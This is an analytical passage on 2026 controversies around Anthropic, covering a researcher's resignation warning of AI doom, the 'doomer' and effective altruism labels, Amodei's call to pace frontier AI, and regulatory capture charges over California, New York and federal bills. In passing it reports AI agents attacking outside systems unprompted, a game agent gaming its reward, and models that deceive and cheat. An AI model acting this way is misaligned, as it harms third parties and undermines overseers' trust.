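Jacob Coxon accepts the label "doomer", which Amodei resents. He is a 27-year-old British mathematician who worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and posted a thread on X, writing that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that neither company was acting responsibly. The thread drew tens of millions of views, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear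 It Could Kill Us*.

Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human intentions. According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, recommended the thread but stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed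 to a follow-up post in which Hubinger said current AI poses little danger of this kind. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that reply but wrongly gives Hubinger's estimate as under 10%.

Coxon told an interviewer that he is "definitely a doomer" if the word means someone who expects us to die unless we change course. His prediction is conditional, much like Amodei's fork, but he is more pessimistic about where the present course leads. They differ more on policy, since Coxon has suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

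Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He said Coxon considered Anthropic the most responsible company and "wasn't calling out to us" but to the whole industry, according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. Coxon may well rank Anthropic above its rivals, but in the thread he accused Anthropic by name of gambling with people's lives. Amodei's reply was generous to his former employee, but it was also rather favorable to Anthropic.

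### Was Coxon's exit an effective altruist campaign?

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) called Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who had entered big technology companies and then chosen when to speak out, with help from a network of effective altruists. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Goertzel conceded that Coxon's fear seemed sincere.

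Parts of this are true. Coxon had signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* adds that he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and joined a circle of rationalists in London after university. He said he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Researchers at nonprofits quickly amplified his posts, and some of those groups' funders have links to effective altruism.

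But other details in the same profile don't fit well with the idea that he infiltrated the labs to further the cause. A former OpenAI colleague described him as a "normal researcher" who wasn't known for talking about safety. He spent three years doing the work that the cause's supporters find most alarming, and he stayed in pretraining after a friend tried to persuade him to leave because it might be dangerous for the world.

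The network helps explain why the story spread so fast, but it isn't evidence about whether Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately. Hubinger and Marks are better sources on that than the people who fund his friends.

### The call to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. The 3,800-word essay gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that July without anyone asking them to.

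He proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

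Amodei said that the pause proposed in 2023 had "made little sense", because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

This change of policy undercuts part of his earlier rebuttal. In 2025 it angered him when people said, "This guy's a doomer, he wants to slow things down", but by September 2026 he did want to slow things down. This is consistent with what he had told Kantrowitz, that he would call for slowing down "a lot" if models got a few years ahead while safety methods stood still. He now thinks something like that is happening.

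Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to admit the evaluators. They could check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, but they wouldn't set that pace, so slowing down depends on agreements with rivals and governments. A critic could judge whether Amodei is serious about slowing down by watching those negotiations.

### How the press explained Anthropic

The best-known portrait of Anthropic as a company of doomers is a July 2023 New York Times report whose headline placed it at the "white-hot center" of AI doomerism. Roose (2023) based the report, *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, on weeks of interviews and meetings at Anthropic's headquarters. The company had only 160 employees at the time. One told him over lunch that there was a 20% chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade, and another had trouble sleeping. Some compared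 themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb.

Roose gave effective altruism its own section, "The E.A. Factor", and wrote that no major AI lab embodied the movement's ethos as fully as Anthropic. He said the company's rivals were very eager to gossip about this. He also reported that both Amodeis rejected the effective altruist label, though they sympathised with some of the ideas. Dario Amodei's denial in October 2026 therefore repeated an earlier one.

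Jared Kaplan gave Roose a different explanation for the fear. He said many people had arrived at Anthropic sceptical of long-term dangers and became worried when they saw how quickly the models improved. If he was right, working there made some people worry whatever they thought of effective altruism. Both explanations can be true, since the first employees could have come from the movement and later ones could have become worried by seeing the technology improve.

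The article ends more hopefully than its headline suggests. Roose found many employees who thought the problem could be solved, and Ben Mann told him, "I'm actually not too concerned". Roose came away reassured and suggested that the technology industry could use a little more doomerism.

The 2025 profiles were less gloomy. *If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born* (Levy, 2025), the Wired profile in which Daniela Amodei played down effective altruism, described something close to utopia in its title. In December, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reported in Fortune that safety was good for sales. Businesses want a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak secrets, and Anthropic said it had more than 300,000 business customers. A company could adopt that kind of caution without holding any view about extinction, so effective altruism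 is much less necessary to explain it.

By autumn 2026 effective altruism had become the main subject of the coverage. The Economist's leader, which Hindustan Times ran, used the movement to explain both the founding of the leading labs and the Trump administration's alarm. It complained that opponents of AI doomerism "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball", meaning they attack the worriers instead of their arguments. It also warned that a small group might come to think only they could be trusted with AI. Coxon had said much the same about his former colleagues.

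The New Republic went further and used the movement to explain the power of Silicon Valley's rich, arguing that effective altruism gives people permission to pile up money and influence for the sake of a better future. This might be true of Sam Bankman-Fried, but it fits Anthropic's founders less well, at least if they keep their promise to give away 80% of their stakes.

In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) described Anthropic as "widely seen as a bastion of EA true believers". This is accurate about Anthropic's reputation, but it is not evidence that the reputation is deserved. Futrelle mocked the administration's theory of an effective altruist conspiracy but argued that the movement had worse faults than doomerism.

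Roose spent weeks with Anthropic's staff and made effective altruism only part of his explanation. The essays of 2026 gave it a much larger role, based mostly on what the movement believes. They are useful on the philosophy, but Roose is a better starting point for understanding why people at Anthropic are afraid.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks extended the insult from individuals to what he described as an organised network, calling Anthropic part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase plays on President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex" of generals and arms makers with a shared interest in military spending. In October 2025 Sacks criticised Jack Clark, who had given a speech comparing AI models to mysterious and sometimes frightening creatures. He accused Anthropic of playing up threats to win rules that would suit it.

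The same donors have funded a good deal of AI safety research, and many of the people involved know each other. But people who share funders can still be right, as cancer research shows. To make the phrase an objection, Sacks would need to show that the money produces the fear and that people without the money don't share it, and Hinton is an obvious counterexample.

The two halves of the accusation are also in some tension, because a doomer sincerely expects disaster and someone who exaggerates threats for commercial gain does not. Each charge could be true of different people, with sincere worriers giving cover to cynical executives. Coxon's testimony suggests otherwise, since he said executives were more frightened in private than in public. He was criticising the company when he said this, and he reportedly left two months before his shares vested.

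### The opposite charge: that Anthropic speeds AI up

Many people who fear AI think Anthropic isn't nearly doomerish enough. According to Hindustan Times, Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for the research organisation METR, wrote that AI companies were racing to create machines far more intelligent than people, and that "we may not survive this".

The argument is that if powerful AI might kill everyone, a company that builds it adds to the danger directly and also pushes its competitors to go faster. On this view, Anthropic should stop unless the good it does outweighs both effects. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that stopping seemed "the only responsible thing to do" for a developer who truly believed in the risk. At the time, a leaked document suggested that Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion for a model ten times as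 capable as the best then available.

Amodei gave Roose three replies. The first was that researchers need powerful models to study the problems of powerful models. The second was that the discoveries that make AI more dangerous often make it safer too, as when a model becomes good enough at language to detect that it is breaking its own rules. The third was that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. Roose found the third reply the least convincing, partly because it assumes that Anthropic's motives will stay pure when safety starts to cost it money.

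These replies can backfire, as the history of GPT-3 shows. Amodei told Kantrowitz that he and his colleagues scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI to study safety techniques that hadn't worked on smaller models. GPT-3 then helped set off the AI boom. Coxon called it his "wow" moment and was working at OpenAI a few years later.

Anthropic's choice of products is stronger evidence for the charge. In the same interview, Amodei said that one advantage of coding was that it "helps you to develop the next model". Mike Krieger, then the company's chief product officer, told Fortune that Anthropic would build specialised products only if they helped solve a general problem in AI or created a "flywheel effect" that sped up progress towards superhuman AI. Claude Code, its tool for programmers, met the second condition. Less than a year later, when Amodei listed reasons to slow down, the first danger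 he named was AI that helps to build AI.

There is also evidence on the other side. Anthropic built a version of Claude months before ChatGPT came out and held it back because it feared misuse. Amodei argues that the company leads a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. On the day Amodei published his September essay, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access.

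Anthropic has very probably sped up AI development, because it is one of a handful of companies at the frontier and has deliberately used its models to build better ones. Nobody can confirm this, since we can't observe how fast AI would have advanced over the last five years without Anthropic. To defend its record, the company has to argue that the safety gains were worth the faster progress.

### Altman and Musk

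Some of Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay within hours, which created a natural test of what the labels track. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Musk said that Amodei was right and that he himself had long been sounding the alarm. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path.

All four men backed a slowdown that week, but critics do not seem to have applied the labels "doomer" and "effective altruist" to them equally. President Trump came closest to treating them alike when he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen", as Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm* reports. The Pentagon attacked effective altruism by name, a criticism aimed much more at Anthropic than at OpenAI or Musk's companies.

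The exceptions do little to change this pattern. The New Republic did connect Musk with effective altruism, but it did so because he had praised and funded parts of the movement, not because he supported pacing. *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a 2026 opinion piece in the New York Times, criticised both Altman and Anthropic for dire talk about AI. Altman can be accused of spreading fear, but people seldom attribute his fear to his philosophy.

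Some of the difference in coverage is fair. Amodei wrote the essay, and the others only endorsed it. He also signed the Giving What We Can pledge and advised Open Philanthropy, so calling him an effective altruist has some basis in his past. But his support for pacing isn't further evidence for the label, since Altman and Musk support it too.

The label "doomer" is harder to defend. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, while Amodei did not and still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. On policy, Musk was therefore closer to the doomers three years before Amodei called for a slowdown. If critics applied the word based on what people believe, they would have used it for Musk first.

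## "Regulatory capture": the charge about Anthropic's policy work

David Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get laws that would hurt its competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve a regulated firm's interests instead of the public's. They have argued about how it happens for half a century.

### How capture works

The economist George Stigler set out the theory of regulatory capture in a 1971 paper, "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that industries usually seek regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, whereas most people assumed it was meant to protect the public. A favourable rule may be worth millions to each of a few firms, while each customer loses only a few dollars and hardly notices. The firms therefore organise and offer politicians votes and money. One favour they want in return is rules that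 keep new competitors out.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in a 1983 paper on "raising rivals' costs" that a rule can help a firm that has to obey it. Suppose two companies each spend $8 to make something that sells for $10. A new safety rule adds 50 cents to the first company's costs and $2.50 to the second's. The second company now loses money at any price below $10.50. The first can charge just under that, keep its profit of about $2 a unit, and take most of its rival's customers. Anthropic therefore can't answer the charge just by pointing out that regulation would bind it too, because the regulation could still raise its rivals' costs more.

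Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, made a related point in 1983. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds. Bootleggers liked the ban too, because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists' public argument made the bootleggers money, even if the Baptists were sincere. A critic of Anthropic can cast effective altruists as the Baptists and the company as the bootlegger, or say that its executives are both.

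A law can make a firm richer and still be a good law. A restaurant with a clean kitchen gains when the city starts inspecting every kitchen, and so do the diners. To prove capture, a critic has to show that the firm's interests made the rules worse for the public.

### The exchange of October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But when we turn on the light, he said, we find "true creatures", the powerful and somewhat unpredictable AI systems of today, and some people are spending enormous sums to convince us that they are only clothes.

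One of his reasons for fear was the behavior of an AI agent that he and Dario Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016. The agent was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It never finished, because it discovered that it could score more by circling in the middle of the course, hitting the same barrel and setting the boat on fire.

Clark named no bill in the speech. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish more about jobs, children's safety and misalignment. He also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". Whether people hear that as a forecast or a plan will depend on whether they trust him.

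Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that the frustration had been building for months.

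Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he defended transparency rules on X by comparing them to the labels on food and medicine. He thought simple rules now, with thresholds to protect start-ups, would help avoid a restrictive reaction like the one that hit nuclear power.

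Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, brought effective altruism into the dispute. He described the movement and the AI safety lobby as old allies of the left, and accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", and acknowledged that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's political donations. Nolan (2025) reports these exchanges in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Neither Krishnan's nor Hoffman's remarks are evidence about who wrote which law.

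Amodei (2025) gave the fullest reply on 21 October, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed Anthropic's common ground with the administration, including a $200 million defence agreement and its praise for the president's AI Action Plan. He said that the California law Anthropic supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

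The point about customers is valid, but it doesn't cover every start-up. Anthropic wants start-ups that build apps on Claude to thrive because they pay it. But a start-up that trains its own frontier model is a competitor, and capture theory predicts that Anthropic would be glad if it left the market.

### The charge in four steps

Sacks's post was too short to contain much argument. Spelled out, it goes like this:

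1. Anthropic shaped the rules.
2. The rules burden its rivals more than they burden Anthropic.
3. Anthropic sought the rules for that reason.
4. The danger it cites is exaggerated.

Whether the danger of AI is exaggerated is a separate question from whether a company profits by warning about it. The first depends on facts about AI, whereas Anthropic's requests to lawmakers are mostly documented.

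### California and New York

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, so it would have applied only to very rich developers. They would have needed a safety plan, an outside auditor and the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them before any harm occurred.

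In July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written, but would if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted the state to stop dictating the contents of safety plans. Under its proposal, the state could sue a company before a catastrophe only over a missing or neglected plan, a false statement or an imminent danger. If a catastrophe did occur, a company's bad plan would count against it in court. Anthropic also wanted to drop the proposed new regulator, narrow the protections for whistleblowers, and extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

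Legislators accepted many of these changes. In August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It expected companies like itself to be able to manage the burden. Google and Meta had expressed concerns about the bill, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to ThePrint. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

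Anthropic did shape SB 1047, but it made the bill lighter for its large rivals as well as for itself. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have done the opposite. Anthropic's changes fit much better with the complaint from the left, shared by many AI safety campaigners, that it used its reputation as the careful lab to weaken the bill. At least one of the changes it requested looks like ordinary commercial interest. Anthropic asked legislators to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models. As it said, the section had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes, but it might also have restricted what Anthropic could charge.

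In its defence, Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what a good safety plan should contain. Its leaders had spent months writing their own and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product, so a state agency could easily have made the wrong practices compulsory. This was a reasonable worry in 2024. The weak part of Anthropic's alternative was its reliance on lawsuits after the harm was done. Fear of being sued does little to prevent the kinds of disaster Anthropic's founders have talked about most, which are so large that they would bankrupt the company anyway, and it does nothing to prevent those that would leave nobody to sue.

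Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which relies on transparency. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it, and was the only major AI company to support it publicly.

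*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, names the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors. Late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. The committee attributes these changes to opponents' concerns, and Anthropic supported the bill. Anthropic therefore helped shape SB 53, most clearly the start-up exemption, but it was one of many participants.

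Sacks could have made more of Anthropic's connection to the working group whose recommendations SB 53 follows. Newsom set up the group after his veto, and one of its three leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Anthropic trustee who now works for the company. Scholars of regulatory capture have long worried about officials who later take jobs with the firms they helped to regulate. But the group published its report seven months before Cuéllar became a trustee, and nobody has produced evidence that he expected a position.

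New York's RAISE Act, which Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored, began as a stricter bill. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Anthropic took no official position at first, and Clark complained on X in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, including the $500 million threshold, that brought it close to SB 53. Anthropic then welcomed it. But the law requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, the deadline that Anthropic had tried to remove from SB 1047.

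Three bills are a small part of the "state regulatory frenzy". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a technology trade group's count of 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. Most states have their own reasons to regulate AI, such as deepfakes and children's safety. Anthropic can't have been "principally responsible" for all of these bills, though it was an important supporter of the laws that apply to frontier labs.

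Anthropic also made two proposals for federal law. The table compares them with the state bills.

| Law or proposal | Size threshold | Anthropic's position | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Moderate: audits and possible liability |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Endorsed | Low: mostly existing practice |
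| RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | As amended, close to SB 53's | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Low, but with a short deadline for reporting incidents |
| Federal transparency proposal (July 2025) | About $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Its own proposal | Low: mostly existing practice |
| Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Its own proposal | High: outside evaluation, fines tied to revenue, power to block models |

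Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are large enough for all of these, along with a handful of other companies.

### A start-up with $20 million in revenue

A start-up that had $20 million in revenue last year has no duties under SB 53 if it builds its product on Claude or trains small models of its own. Almost every AI start-up is in this position.

Now suppose that it wants to train a frontier model, one above 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the job would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that comes to about $140 million, or seven years of the start-up's revenue, although newer chips would bring the cost down. If investors pay for it, the start-up becomes what the law calls a frontier developer. It then has to do four things:

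- publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- protect whistleblowers
- avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk

The start-up doesn't have to publish a safety framework or its risk assessments until its revenue has grown 25-fold. But the law also counts affiliates' revenue, so a start-up controlled by a large company could face the full set of duties immediately.

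Amodei was therefore slightly wrong when he wrote that the law applied only to the very largest companies. But Sacks's claim about damage to start-ups is much less accurate, because a company that can spend $140 million on a training run can afford to write a short report.

### Fixed costs and later tightening

Critics have a better argument about companies just above the threshold. Writing a safety framework costs about the same for a medium-sized lab as for a giant. Suppose complying with SB 53 costs $5 million a year. At its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend about 0.015% of its revenue on compliance, and less than 20 minutes of revenue would cover a $1 million fine. A lab that earns $500 million a year would spend 1% of its revenue on compliance.

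Anthropic had also already done much of the work that SB 53 requires. It had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and the law lets a developer use the system card it publishes with a model as its transparency report. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) appeared less than two weeks before the law took effect. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar safety policies, so the law mainly adds work for large companies that had no safety policy or only a vague one.

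The company was open about wanting this. In its endorsement it warned that without a law, labs might cut back their safety work to compete, and it looked forward to "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Wiener's office also spoke of a level playing field in a California State Senate press release. Such a law raises rivals' costs, at least up to the level Anthropic had chosen for itself. So does any law that makes careless firms do what careful ones already do, and this one doesn't look like capture unless the disclosures are useless to the public.

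The other argument is that a light law can become stricter. Once a state has a list of covered companies, legislators can add duties or lower the threshold for coverage. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53.

Anthropic has partly confirmed this suspicion. In June 2026 it published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which lowers the computing threshold tenfold. Anthropic also wants governments to be able to block dangerous models and impose fines tied to a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems.

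However, the framework has no lower tier. The start-up with $20 million in revenue would be entirely exempt, even with a frontier model, unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. In that respect Anthropic's proposal is easier on small companies than SB 53. It poses the greatest risk to well-funded laboratories that have little revenue but spend heavily on research. Fernandez found it hard to imagine a start-up reaching the thresholds, but WIRED wrote that a handful of promising ones arguably could. The rules could make it harder for those start-ups to catch up with Anthropic.

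### The fight over federal law

In 2025 congressional Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei called it "too blunt", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters of the ban say that fifty sets of state rules hurt small companies most, because large ones can afford the lawyers. In their view, Anthropic was defending its advantage over smaller companies by opposing the ban.

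Amodei said Anthropic opposed the ban because it offered no federal law in place of the state ones, and that the company would prefer a single national standard. A company that simply wanted fewer rules for itself would have supported the ban, so Anthropic's opposition is evidence against that motive, though not against the one Sacks alleged. Only one senator voted to keep the ban, so Anthropic's lobbying probably didn't decide the vote.

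*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic again urged Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law. Then on 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Every other federal agency would have lost the power to suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

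Safety advocates were furious about the draft, which they found weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. Under Anthropic's version, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry". A year earlier, Encode had sponsored SB 53 and Anthropic had supported it. Members of what Krishnan had described as an "AI safety industrial complex" were now fighting one another.

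Zvi Mowshowitz directly accused Anthropic of self-interest in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, writing that the company seemed "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Bullock was milder. He gave Anthropic some credit for a "pretty reasonable" bill and pointed out that a company might sensibly want weaker shutdown powers if it didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had good reason for such distrust by then, since it was already in conflict with the Trump administration.

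Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft had never included everything the company wanted. He said any override of state law should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and promised to rewrite that part so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz responded in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this was better than defending the text, but still unacceptable.

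The leaked bill is the best evidence that Anthropic's business interests affect its policy work, but it only weakly supports Sacks's version of the charge, because a law that makes models hard to block protects OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. If this was capture, it was the older kind that Stigler described, in which an industry gets a regulator it finds acceptable.

### Money in the midterms

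Stigler thought that firms pay for the regulation they want. In 2026, AI companies and their executives spent a lot of money on politics, much of it through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates directly.

The industry's main group, Leading the Future, came first. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million to promote lighter regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Adam Kovacevich's view that Anthropic's work on state laws had provoked the launch. Kovacevich runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 53.

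In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has its own super PACs (Anthropic 2026). Anthropic denied that the policies were designed to benefit it or hold back smaller developers, and said that they meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". In July it gave another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic 2026). Bloomberg's headline about the first gift, however, was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

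The restriction makes less difference than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action had plenty of other money, having raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it on campaigns.

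The two sides fought hardest over a congressional seat in Manhattan. Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary in June. Groups that favour regulation spent $19 million to help him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who told both AI factions that he wouldn't take direction from them and then promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores.

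NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals for November:

| Group | Spent on the midterms | Candidates for Congress | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Over $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future's success rate was higher (85% against 59%), but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Some of the winners it backed don't share its views. Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation after the group had spent more than $2 million supporting him.

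Wiener was one of the winning candidates Public First backed. The group sent $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Wiener wrote SB 1047 in a form that Anthropic refused to support, and he has a long record of his own on AI policy, which weakens a possible charge that the money rewarded him for writing the laws Anthropic wanted. The payments do show that Anthropic and its chief executive are willing to spend heavily on AI policy. The funders of Leading the Future also stand to profit from the policies they pay for, so we can't judge from the spending which side has the public's interest at heart.

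### What would show motive

The best evidence would be an internal document, such as a memo from Anthropic's policy team ranking bills by how badly they would hurt OpenAI or a new laboratory. Such a memo would settle the matter for most people, but nobody has published one. A lawsuit or a congressional investigation might produce it, or might produce memos that discuss only the risk of bioweapons.

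Without documents, the next best evidence comes from cases where safety and commercial advantage favor different policies, such as the size threshold. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would push for a low threshold and resist raising it. Anthropic's federal proposal in July 2025 suggested a threshold of about $100 million in revenue. When California's legislators raised theirs to $500 million, Anthropic still endorsed the bill, and it used the higher figure in its 2026 framework. This is fairly strong evidence that it wasn't trying to burden start-ups.

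There is less evidence about Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic says openly that it wants them to follow the same rules, for safety reasons that are also good for its business. Each law it has backed so far treats Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alike. Fighting for a rule that cost Anthropic more than it cost the other two would be more revealing.

A good test of the charge may come in the next Congress. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, released a plan to change the bill so that stronger state laws would survive it. Anthropic would then face the federal rules and whatever California or New York chose to add, without the protection from state law that its own draft had included. Mowshowitz's suspicion will look weaker if Anthropic supports Trahan's version. If the company lobbies for the bill to override stronger state laws, he will have a better case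 than Sacks did.

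## Disputes with rival executives over chips, jobs and open models

Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang have argued in public since 2025 about whether America should sell AI chips to China, whether AI will wipe out office jobs, and whether companies should let anyone download their models. Each has suggested that the other's principles are good for business. Both are right, but a company can profit from a position without holding it for that reason, as with the AI laws Anthropic has supported. A more revealing test is whether Anthropic or Nvidia has taken a position that cost it money.

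### Export controls and the lobsters

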